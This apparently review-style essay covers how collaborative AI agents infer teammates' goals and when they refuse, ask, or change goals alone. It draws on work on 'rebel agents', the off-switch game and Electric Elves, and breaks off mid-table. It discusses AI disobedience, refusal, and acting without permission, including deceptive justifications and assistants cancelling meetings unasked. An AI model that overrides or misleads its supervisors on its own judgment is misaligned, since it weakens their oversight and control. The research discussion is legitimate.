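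An agent can infer what its teammates want from what they do and say, or rely on priorities they gave it beforehand. Inference is difficult when different goals produce the same behaviour, and the stated priorities may not cover every situation.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member is an agent that drives a simulated ground vehicle alongside a squad of soldiers. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) assumes that soldiers under fire won't stop to enter a new goal into an interface, so the agent has to notice for itself when the squad's goal changes.

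Suppose the squad is patrolling, then turns round and hurries back the way it came. The agent never observes actions directly. It observes only parts of the world's state, such as the soldiers' positions, and overhears speech. A language interpreter uses a small grammar of military phrases to turn the speech into facts. An explanation generator then searches for a history of actions and events that would account for everything the agent has observed. Here, it might find that each soldier is moving back along the route.

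A plan recogniser compares these inferred actions with a library of known plans, each stored with its goal, and returns the closest match. If the match is a retreat, the agent concludes that the squad has stopped patrolling and wants to get away.

In the proposed design, a goal selector then takes the list of teammates' current goals, T = (g₁, …, gₙ), and returns a goal for the agent. If the teammates' goal changes to retreating, the agent can infer a threat that it hasn't detected itself, because soldiers rarely retreat for no reason, and retreat with them. Gillespie and colleagues also considered comparing current goals with earlier ones. If a soldier who has always been a scout takes on a goal reserved for squad leaders, something has probably happened to the leader, and the agent could report this to central command.

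Their case study tested only part of this chain, in one scripted reconnaissance mission. An unknown person fires a shot, and a soldier calls out "Man down". The explanation generator found two histories that fitted these events. Either the shot had hit someone, or someone had been injured since the start and the soldier was only now commenting on it. Two soldiers had already changed their goals by then, but the plan recogniser didn't detect this until a further observation showed one of them taking a defensive position by a tree. It then correctly reported that both were responding to a sniper.

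The agent recognised a changed goal, after a delay, in a scenario that its designers had written. Most of the goal selector was still future work, and the agent's own goal stayed fixed, so it never had to decide whether to retreat. Gillespie and colleagues planned to measure accuracy in later experiments.

An early mistake in the chain can lead the agent to adopt the wrong goal. The explanation generator passes only its most plausible history to the plan recogniser, which returns only its best match. If the plan library contains no retreat, the recogniser will match a retreat to some other plan. To use invented figures, if interpreting, explaining and recognising were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the agent would get all three right only about 73% of the time.

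In the Squad Member, one recognition error can lead to another. The plan recogniser sends its predicted plan back to the explanation generator, which uses it to guess what the soldiers are doing. This saves time when the prediction is right. But if the agent wrongly believes that a retreating squad is still on patrol, it may interpret the next ambiguous movement as part of the patrol, which then seems to confirm the mistake, and the agent could end up patrolling alone. If it wrongly believes that the squad is retreating, it could retreat from a threat that doesn't exist, and soldiers who saw it go might take that as a warning. Gillespie and colleagues planned to have an expert write the criteria for changing goals, because a wrong switch could affect the squad's mission.

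### How accurate is goal recognition?

In *Flexible Plan-Subplan Matching for Plan Recognition in Case-Based Agents*, Frazer, Vattam and Aha (2015) tested the matching step of the Squad Member's plan recogniser on 100 plans for stacking blocks. They corrupted up to half of each plan with missing, mislabelled and extra actions. Then they showed the recogniser each plan a few steps at a time and counted how often it picked the right plan from the library.

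The existing matcher reached 50% accuracy only when errors were at 10% or below, and only after seeing the whole plan, which is too late to help a teammate carry it out. A new matcher reached 50% after seeing a fifth of the actions, at every error level. Guessing would have scored 1%. The test was strict, because it counted a different plan with the same goal as a miss, but the right plan was always in the library, which nobody can guarantee for soldiers under fire.

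Accuracy also depends on how much information the recogniser has about its teammate's internal workings. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina, Kathnaraju and colleagues, 2020) compares two recognisers using an artificial player in the video game Minecraft that pursued goals such as obtaining bread or beef. PANDA-REC uses a model of how each task breaks down into steps. AToM, a model of how people infer what others are thinking, compares its observations with examples it has learned from.

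| Evidence about the player | PANDA-REC | AToM |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual plan | 100% | 92% |
| Its own report of its actions | 63% | 90% |
| Only what an onlooker could see | 30% | 90% |

An onlooker can see which direction the player is walking, but not what it is walking towards. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. PANDA-REC's accuracy fell partly because its model was built to use the missing details. When Rabkina and colleagues gave it a model based only on external observations, its accuracy returned to 63%. AToM did well after training on recordings of the same kind of player pursuing the same goals, but a rescue robot may have few recordings of its team.

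People also behave less efficiently than planning programs. If a medic takes a longer route because she knows it better, a recogniser that assumes she will take the shortest one may wrongly infer that her goal has changed. *GRAIL* (2026) addresses this by learning from examples of how agents actually behave. In simulation, its recognisers generally did better than ones that assume near-optimal behaviour, except when the examples were perfect or there were very few possible goals.

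### When a teammate changes her mind

Most goal recognition methods assume that the person's goal stays the same. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that looks for changes in the person's goal. The person and the robot take turns doing the steps of a recipe, and the person may switch to another recipe partway through without telling the robot.

The robot keeps several hypotheses about which of the person's past actions still count towards her current goal. If no hypothesis fits a recipe it knows, it concludes that she has switched goals. It then looks for past actions that fit a recipe when combined with her latest one. It favours actions that many recipes share, such as chopping fruit, which is as useful for a parfait as for a smoothie.

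The robot also chooses actions that help it learn her goal. It does the steps that would help with many of the remaining recipes, leaving her the steps that reveal which one she has chosen. The rescue robot could similarly offer to carry one of the medics' cases, which would help them whether they were leaving or moving to the west wing, and then see which way they walked.

Ghose and colleagues simulated a cook switching recipes, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. After a switch, their method stopped making wrong guesses sooner than the three methods they compared it with, even if the cook made a mistake at one step in ten. They also tried it on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the change when the yoghurt went into a glass instead of the blender. The method needs a complete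 list of possible goals and strict turn-taking, and a rescue team can't provide either.

The timing of an inference matters in any such system. *MindZero* (2026), which trains a helper to infer goals as it works, notes that a late inference limits how much the helper can do, while an early, wrong one can bring large penalties. If the rescue robot decides too soon that the medics are leaving and drops the map, the engineer suffers the consequences.

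Imperfect predictions of a teammate's actions can still be useful. In *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan built a household agent that predicted the next action of its teammate, a simulated person, with 85% accuracy. Without these predictions, the pair needed about 10% more steps because the agent sometimes duplicated its teammate's work.

### Trials with real people

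A larger test with people comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent works with a partner it has never met. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a trial of an agent called TALENTS with 119 people recruited online. They played a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes against the clock.

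TALENTS first learns K typical strategies from recordings of other programs playing, and trains a response to each. During a game, it gives each strategy c a weight w_c, its confidence that the partner is following that strategy. Each strategy predicts the partner's next action. The loss ℓ_c measures how unlikely the partner's actual action was under strategy c. The agent then updates its weights in two steps:

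- w̃_c ∝ w_c · exp(−η ℓ_c), scaled so that the weights add up to 1
- w_c ← (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

The first line moves confidence towards strategies that predicted well, at a speed set by η. The second takes a fraction α of the total and shares it equally among all the strategies. With four strategies and α at 0.1, no weight can fall below 0.025, so a strategy that the agent had almost ruled out can recover quickly if the partner takes it up. The researchers tested this by swapping one simulated partner for another halfway through a game. A version of the agent without the sharing step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

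In the trial with people, each participant played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports a smaller trial in the same game, with 10 single players and 10 pairs. Each pair played with one agent. The paper's own agent scored significantly higher than rival agents on some kitchen layouts.

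These trials are good evidence that an agent can adapt to real people by watching them. But the game fixed the goal, which was to deliver dishes, so TALENTS only had to work out how its partner was pursuing it. TALENTS can also generalise only to partners who behave much like those in its training data. Recognising that a player had lost interest in the dishes and wanted to do something else would be a different problem, closer to the example of the medics packing up.

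### Supervisors who are out of sight

Floyd and colleagues point out that the Squad Member can infer goals only from teammates it can observe. It cannot observe a supervisor who gives instructions at the start of a mission and then stays at headquarters, so it has to work out what she would want from what it already knows about her.

One simple method is M-ARTUE's, which counts the supervisor's goals as one of its three needs, or "motivators". It multiplies each motivator's urgency u_m in the current state s by the fitness f_m of X_g, the states it expects to pass through while pursuing goal g, and chooses the goal with the highest total:

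score(g) = Σ_m u_m(s) · f_m(X_g)

The social motivator becomes more urgent the longer the agent goes without achieving one of its operator's goals, and any plan that achieves one gets a high fitness. The exploration motivator starts out urgent and becomes less so, and it favours plans that visit new states. The opportunity motivator becomes more urgent as resources run down, and it favours plans that conserve resources and keep options open.

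Suppose the map and the west wing would use equal resources, so that only the social and exploration motivators matter. In this invented example, the map has a social fitness of 1 and an exploration fitness of 0.4, while the west wing has a social fitness of 0 and an exploration fitness of 0.9. Early on, social urgency is 0.2 and exploration urgency is 0.9, so the map scores 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56, the west wing scores 0.81, and the robot goes west. Later, social urgency is 0.8 and exploration urgency is 0.3, so the map scores 0.92, the west wing scores 0.27, and the robot stays.

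The robot's choice depends on how long it has been working, not on whether anyone is trapped. M-ARTUE's designers tested it by having it move simulated Mars rovers to set destinations, a task in which nobody wanted anything beyond the operator's goals. M-ARTUE cannot estimate what a supervisor would think of a goal she never mentioned.

### Incomplete preferences

Floyd and colleagues designed their method to make that estimate from whatever preferences the supervisor has stated, which they expect to be incomplete. She may mention only what she thinks is relevant, and leave out safety because she foresees no danger. She may be vague, and ask the robot to "drive slowly" without giving a speed. She may never have considered the matter, or may withhold information from an agent she doesn't yet trust.

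Their simulated missions involve four factors: time, the agent's own safety, information and humanitarian assistance. The table shows the scores for the goal that each unexpected event can prompt.

| Event | Possible goal | Time | Agent safety | Information | Humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous device | Dispose of it | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Person with information | Talk to them | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
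| Suspicious location | Investigate it | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Damaged path | Take a detour | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's utility formula is the weighted sum described earlier, with a constant Cᵢ for each factor:

utility = C₁·f₁·p₁ + … + Cₙ·fₙ·pₙ

Here fᵢ is the goal's score on factor i and pᵢ is the supervisor's stated preference. Her true preferences are numbers between 0 and 1, but the agent is told at most whether each one is LOW (below 0.25), MEDIUM (0.25 to 0.75) or HIGH (above 0.75).

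Suppose the robot learns of a dangerous device. The supervisor has said that time is HIGH and humanitarian aid is MEDIUM, and has said nothing about safety. Set every constant to 1 and use the midpoint of each range, so that time is 0.875 and humanitarian aid is 0.5. The agent could deal with her silence in two ways:

- If it ignores safety, the utility of disposing of the device is −0.875 + 0.5 = −0.375.
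- If it gives safety a default value of 0.5, the utility is −0.875 + 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.125.

The agent discards any soft goal whose utility is zero or less, so in the first case it leaves the device where it is. In the second case, it considers including disposal in its plan. The supervisor gives the same instructions in both cases, so whether the agent considers the goal depends on how the designer decided to treat goals the supervisor doesn't mention. Floyd and colleagues list both treatments as options but don't specify which they used in their experiments.

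Ignoring the supervisor's silence also biases the agent against new goals. All four goals in the table take time, so if the supervisor mentions only time, the agent will reject them all.

How an agent should treat a preference its supervisor didn't state depends on why she didn't state it. If she left out safety because she expected no danger, her silence is no longer informative once the robot finds a dangerous device, and a default value is probably closer to what she wants. If she left it out because the robot is cheap and she doesn't mind losing it, ignoring safety is correct. In the simulation, a random draw decided which preferences the supervisor stated, so her silence carried no information about what she wanted. The experiments therefore can't show how an agent should interpret a real person's silence.

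### Choosing goals inside the planner

The agent passes its hard and soft goals to a partial satisfaction planner, which may achieve only some of them. The planner looks for the plan with the greatest net benefit, meaning the total utility of the goals achieved minus the cost of the actions, so it may leave out a soft goal even if that goal has positive utility. Hard goals go into the plan whatever their estimated utility, so this method gives the agent no grounds for refusing one.

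Suppose each action subtracts 0.01 from a plan's value and disposing of the device would add 20 actions to the robot's route. The deduction would be 0.20, which is more than the utility of 0.125, so the planner leaves the device out. If another worthwhile goal already takes the robot close to the device, disposal might add only five actions. The deduction falls to 0.05, and the planner includes disposal. An agent that selects its goals before planning can't account for this, because it hasn't yet calculated how many actions each goal will add in combination with the others.

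Floyd and colleagues compared this hybrid agent with three alternatives. Each trial had eight random events, and the supervisor stated anywhere from none to all four of her preferences. An agent's score was the true utility of the soft goals it achieved, minus a penalty for each action and another for failing the supervisor's initial goal. They ran 25 experiments of 1,000 trials each.

| Agent | Mean score |
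|---|---|
| Hybrid: chooses among soft goals while planning | 30,693 |
| Selects only high-utility goals, then treats them as hard | 4,136 |
| Treats every goal as hard | 2,375 |
| Pursues only the supervisor's initial goal | −3,442 |

The agent that selected only high-utility goals was too cautious and passed up less valuable goals that it could have achieved with little effort. The agent that treated every goal as hard did very well when it could achieve them all and very badly when it couldn't. The agent with a single goal finished with a score below zero because its actions lost it utility and it earned nothing extra.

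The hybrid agent's lead was large and statistically significant, but it is mainly evidence for choosing goals inside the planner, because the high-utility agent also used the supervisor's preferences and scored far lower. Floyd and colleagues didn't test a hybrid agent that ignored her preferences or one that knew them all, so the results don't show how much knowing some of them helped.

The test also favoured the agent, because the simulated supervisor judged its work with the same linear formula that the agent used to predict her judgement, except that hers used her true preferences. A real supervisor may not add up time and safety in this way. She might accept any delay to save a life, or refuse any risk to the robot once it has found something important.

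Floyd and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the agent could learn a supervisor's preferences from her evaluations over several missions, and ask her why her preferences have changed. Recording her reasons from the start would help. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes seven questions for organising information about a person's goal, including who is responsible for it, how they are pursuing it and which broader objectives it serves. A preference of HIGH for time answers none of these questions. If the supervisor had added that she wanted speed because the building was empty, the robot could have realised, on hearing a voice in the west wing, that her reason might no longer hold.

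## When should an agent refuse a goal, ask, or change it alone?

Once the rescue robot has reason to doubt that the supervisor would still give the same order, it could refuse to continue mapping, ask her what she wants, or go west without permission. Refusing or asking gives her a chance to respond, but if the robot goes west without permission, she may find out only when the map doesn't arrive.

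### Reasons for refusal

Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, list six reasons an agent might reject a goal from a teammate:

- It has information the person lacks. While helping someone carry a box through a warehouse, the agent sees a dangerous obstacle behind them and stops.
- It has competing assignments. A supervisor has told it to survey an area, so it declines another teammate's request to help clear a path.
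- It can't achieve the goal, perhaps because its battery is too low.
- Pursuing the goal would be dangerous. To meet a tight deadline, a drone might have to fly through a forest too fast to avoid the trees.
- The goal conflicts with its ethical rules, as when someone asks it to hurt another person.
- The goal breaks a rule of the task, such as a delivery address outside the permitted area.

Some of these disagreements end as soon as the agent shares what it knows. The person carrying the box will also want to stop once he knows about the obstacle. Aha and Coman (2017) argue in *The AI Rebellion* that refusals usually arise from unequal access to information. If so, an agent should usually first report what it knows, and may then not need to refuse.

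Sharing information won't settle every disagreement between a person and an agent. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a household robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The owner already knows he is an alcoholic, and he and the robot disagree about who should decide what he drinks.

### Rebel agents

In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) use the term "rebel agent" for an agent that can oppose others' attitudes and behaviour, or the goals or plans they assign to it. The term covers anything from reluctance to outright rejection by an agent that normally cooperates, even though "rebel" suggests hostility.

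They classify rebellion in three ways. It can be explicit, as when a robot says no, or implicit, as when it merely gives an opinion that differs from everyone else's. It can concern the agent's own behaviour or someone else's. It can also be a reaction to a request or be initiated by the agent. A robot that refuses an order to enter a burning corridor is reacting to a request about its own behaviour. If it warns the medics, unasked, to stay out of that corridor, it is initiating an objection to their behaviour.

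The framework also divides rebellion into stages. In pre-rebellion, the agent observes anything that might give it reason to object. In deliberation, it weighs motivating factors, which give it a reason to rebel, and supporting factors, which affect whether and how it should. For the rescue robot, a possible survivor is a motivating factor, and the chance that an objection will change the supervisor's mind is a supporting one. The agent then expresses its objection. In post-rebellion, it insists or gives way, depending on the reaction, and tries to repair any damage to the relationship.

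Coman and Aha add "counternarrative intelligence", the ability to justify a rebellion with an alternative account, sincere or deceptive. Deceptive accounts would be a serious defect in a rescue team, because a robot that favoured exploring could report a probable echo as a probable survivor, and the supervisor would have no way to check.

The framework helps a designer list what an agent should consider, but it does not specify how strong the reasons must be. Aha and Coman raise the possibility of a numerical threshold for discontent but do not propose one.

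### Mirsky's scale

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, links the kind of disobedience to how much autonomy the agent already has.

| Level | Autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a factory arm repeats fixed movements | None, though a fault may look like it |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions: a grammar checker | Corrects a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
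| 2 | Does well-defined sub-tasks alone: a robot vacuum | Refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in the way |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions: a surgical robot | Pauses a person's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within limits that people can override: a warehouse robot | Leaves its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions: a system that runs a farm | Switches the farm to a crop outside its mission |

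On this scale, changing a goal alone takes more autonomy than refusing one. A guide dog that refuses to step into traffic is disobeying at level 2. When it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, it briefly takes control, which is level 3. The rescue robot would be at level 2 if it refused to enter an unsafe corridor. If it left the map to look for a caller, it would probably be closer to level 4, because it would exceed the limits of its assignment.

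An agent can also disobey before an order becomes dangerous. In another of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely make the next turn its handler wants, but the route leads to a crossing the handler can't use. The robot immediately proposes a different route, which keeps the handler safe and still gets him to his destination.

Mirsky sets three conditions for early work on such agents. First, an agent should have a persistent mission, meaning objectives it always keeps, and its objectives should fully match those of its human teammates. Second, designers should clearly define where the agent may act alone, and study it first in controlled settings. Third, human designers should keep ultimate control, for instance over the thresholds at which a surgical robot may act in an emergency.

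### The case for obedience

Slavkovik and colleagues retell a story by the AI researchers Cohen and Levesque about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees. Twenty minutes later there is no beer. Willie explains that it decided to do something else, and the owner sends it back to the manufacturer.

An agent that refuses an order relies on its own reading of the situation, which may be wrong. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes such an error in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California used to manage their meetings in 2000. One assistant wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. An agent often can't catch such a mistake by thinking harder, since it would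 check its conclusion with the same faulty model.

An agent may read the facts correctly and still lack the authority to act on them. How much risk the medics should take to find one caller depends on priorities, and the team has given that decision to the supervisor, who also has to answer for the result. If the robot overrules her and someone dies, it is unclear who is responsible, as Mirsky acknowledges.

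Dannenhauer and colleagues concede that an agent that can rebel is harder for others to predict. The engineer has to plan for the map not arriving, even on days when the robot obeys. An outsider could also exploit the robot's willingness to change goals, for example by playing a recording of a cry for help to lure it away from the east wing. Mirsky notes that people get language models to break safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and warns that others could similarly turn an agent's capacity to disobey against its safeguards.

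These are good reasons for the robot not to go west on its own initiative, but an obedient robot can still report the voice it heard and let the supervisor decide.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent does better by letting a person decide. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It wants to maximise that value but doesn't know what it is. It has three options:

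- act immediately, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which yields 0

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is positive, even when the robot is fairly confident the action is good.

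A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so waiting for her decision is as good as deciding alone only if she never makes a mistake. Deciding alone can be right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Most supervisors are somewhere between a toddler and a perfectly rational human. For someone who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

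Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the action's value and her decisions follow that value closely. The second is large when the robot strongly favors or opposes the action and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

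A designer can't just make the robot as doubtful as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with more doubt than the evidence warranted were more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

### Should the rescue robot ask?

The same reasoning applies to a change of goal if "switching off" means carrying on with the map. In this invented example, the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the voice belongs to a survivor nobody else is helping. Turning west would be worth 10 more than carrying on if it does, and 20 less if it doesn't, because the medics would then lose the map for nothing.

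If the robot acts alone, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly better than the 0 from carrying on.

Now suppose it asks a supervisor who gives the wrong answer with probability e, and asking costs c. If there is a survivor, she sends the robot west with probability 1 − e. If there isn't, she sends it west by mistake with probability e. The value of asking is

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e − c = 7 − 13e − c

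With c at 1, asking is better than acting alone when 6 − 13e > 1, which means e is below about 0.38. So the robot should ask even a supervisor who is wrong a third of the time. Asking helps this much because the robot's own choice is nearly a toss-up and a mistake carries a large penalty.

The answer also depends on the robot's confidence. The next table keeps the same payoffs and a penalty of 1 for asking, and it shows the ranges of confidence in which the robot should ask. The robot should carry on with the map if its confidence is below the range, and turn west without asking if it is above.

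| Supervisor's error rate | Robot should ask if its confidence in a survivor is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% to 95% |
| 10% | 27% to 89% |
| 20% | 42% to 83% |
| 30% | 54% to 76% |
| 40% | 64% to 69% |

An overconfident robot will ask too rarely. Suppose it is 97% sure whenever it hears a voice like this, but is right only 70% of the time. With a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, it will go west without asking and average 1, when asking would have averaged 4.7. The calculation can't prevent this error, because it uses the robot's confidence as an input.

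Asking can also lower people's opinion of an agent. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* describes an experiment in which a robot interrupted people to get information about their task. They rated it as significantly less helpful, even when the interruptions caused no measurable decline in team performance. If c measures only lost time, it leaves out this effect.

### When each side knows something different

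The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

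| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So always deferring can be a mistake even when the human is perfectly rational and there is no penalty for asking.

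The difficulty disappears if either of them can tell the other everything they have observed, because the one who receives the information then knows more and can decide. What the rescue robot includes in its question therefore matters. If it sends a recording of the voice with its location, the supervisor can compare it with what she knows about the other crews, but if it only asks "May I go west?", she has to guess. Partial communication is less reliable, since Garber and colleagues prove that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer less often.

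*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler. The handler proposes each action, and the dog either obeys or blocks it. The handler can recognise an action that leads straight to the goal, but only the dog can tell which actions are harmful. The dog earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

If the goal is reachable, the handler gets there unharmed when both sides play their best. But there can be "safety traps", sets of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal. In a trap, the handler keeps proposing actions, the dog keeps blocking them, and the handler never reaches the goal. The dog benefits because it earns a point for every harmful proposal it blocks. A robot with that reward could refuse every route into the east wing without telling the engineer that she will never get a map. After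 a few refusals, it should propose another goal or report that this one can't be reached.

Hornig and Mirsky assume that the dog never misjudges a danger and that the environment doesn't change. A collapsing building meets neither condition.

### When the robot has the wrong model of its supervisor

Robots also have to learn what people want from the orders people give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from the orders and then does whatever best fits that estimate. In this comparison, the human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order.

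They prove that a robot with a correct model and the best estimate of what the human wants never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

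The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Suppose the robot's model contains three routes that differ only in speed. The supervisor orders it to take the second-fastest, because the fastest crosses a weak floor. No preference about speed would make the second-fastest route best, so the robot treats her order as a mistake. If it believes she is in a hurry, it takes the fastest route, across the weak floor.

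Including irrelevant factors did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but the robot still ended up with the full advantage. Designers who aren't sure whether a supervisor cares about a factor should therefore include it in the model. Agents like the one Floyd and colleagues built, which scores every goal on just four factors, may leave out something a supervisor cares about.

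Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its method would have followed that order if it had come first. A robot that picks the preferences under which the orders are most probable should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this check recovered much of what the robot would otherwise have lost.

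They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should for now "err on the side of obedience". They tested this on simulated humans whose mistakes followed a simple formula. Real supervisors make mistakes for reasons the formula leaves out, such as wrongly believing a building is empty.

### When no answer comes in time

If the radio is dead, the robot can't ask, so it has to choose between turning west alone, worth 1, and carrying on, worth 0. It should turn west, but only narrowly. If the chance of a survivor were 66% instead of 70%, it should carry on.

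Often the robot won't know whether an answer will come. Adjustable autonomy is the study of when an agent should hand a decision to someone else and when it should take it back. An early version of the Electric Elves assistants learned from users which decisions to leave to them. If a user didn't reply, the assistant waited indefinitely while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then told the assistants to act alone after five minutes without a reply. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

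Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with strategies that can transfer control several times. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for changing the team's arrangements to allow more time, such as postponing a meeting. The strategy H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". They score a strategy by the quality of the decision minus what the team loses through waiting and through any D, averaged over the possible reply times. The agent should take a decision back once it expects the team to lose more from further waiting than it would gain from the human's better judgement.

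No strategy is best in every situation, so the assistants changed strategy when their users moved. Users typically replied within five minutes at their desks but took an hour on a handheld device. Over seven months, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions sensible, though they were themselves among the users.

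For the rescue robot, let r be the probability that the supervisor replies. Suppose she errs 10% of the time and any reply comes immediately. If none comes, the robot has lost five minutes, and reaching a survivor is now worth only 8. Turning west would then average 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4, so the robot should carry on with the map. Asking is therefore worth 5.7r − 1, which beats acting alone only if r is above about 0.35. If r is lower, the robot should go west immediately. A robot that followed H(5)A would wait and, if no reply came, go west when the trip was no longer worthwhile.

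The robot can also look for its own version of D. It might tell the engineer over a local link that the map will be ten minutes late, or drive to a junction from which it can still reach either wing. Postponing has drawbacks too. Scerri and colleagues found that it helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

People can settle some of these questions beforehand. Users of Electric Elves could forbid their assistants to act alone in particular circumstances, such as the last five minutes before a meeting. The supervisor could likewise tell the robot that, if it loses contact, it may abandon the map only when it is at least 90% sure there is a survivor. At 70%, the robot would keep mapping, giving up an expected gain of 1 to avoid a 30% chance of losing 20. The engineer would also know what to expect from the robot.

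### Who may override a refusal?

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that if the robot refuses an order and the supervisor repeats it, the reason for the refusal should determine who makes the final decision.

| Reason for refusal | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
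| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another agent should do the task | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is ethical or legal, she must also discuss it with the machine. A user can accept a danger to herself, but nearby workers can't consent to a risk that someone else imposes on them.

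That argument is sound, but the table doesn't follow it consistently. One example is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients can't consent either, yet the user could force the assistant to send the emails by accepting liability. Slavkovik and colleagues also say that a blind owner should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, although the table lets users override a refusal when the danger is to themselves. They probably need a rule that an override counts only if the person has the information the machine has, which would exclude the owner, who doesn't know the car is there.

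Mirsky leaves ultimate control with the designers, which is of little help to a supervisor who needs an answer over the radio.

Neither proposal takes account of how sure the robot is. Suppose the robot reports the voice, and the supervisor replies that the voice belongs to another crew and tells the robot to carry on. If the robot has classed the order as a danger to other people, she cannot override its refusal under the rules in the table. But her reply is also evidence. If she is wrong 10% of the time, her reply lowers the chance of a survivor from 70% to about 21%. Turning west would then average about −14, so the robot would no longer have grounds for refusing.

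If the robot can see the caller trapped under a beam, the supervisor's reply hardly changes the odds. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a nurse robot ignores one patient's request for water because another is showing signs of cardiac arrest. They would not let anyone override that decision. A designer who puts the supervisor's authority first would have the robot show her the picture of the trapped caller and then do as she says.

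## How is refusal built into an agent, and how do such agents perform?

A robot can understand an order and still have good reason not to carry it out. In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) added a step between understanding a spoken command and adopting it as a goal, and demonstrated it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

The robot accepts a command only if five "felicity conditions" hold. The last column gives invented examples from the rescue.

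| Condition | What the robot checks | When the rescue robot would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | It has no procedure for opening a hydraulic door |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it, now and normally | Its arm has jammed |
| Goal priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | It is carrying oxygen to a casualty |
| Social role and obligation | Whether its role obliges it to do this | A passer-by gives the order |
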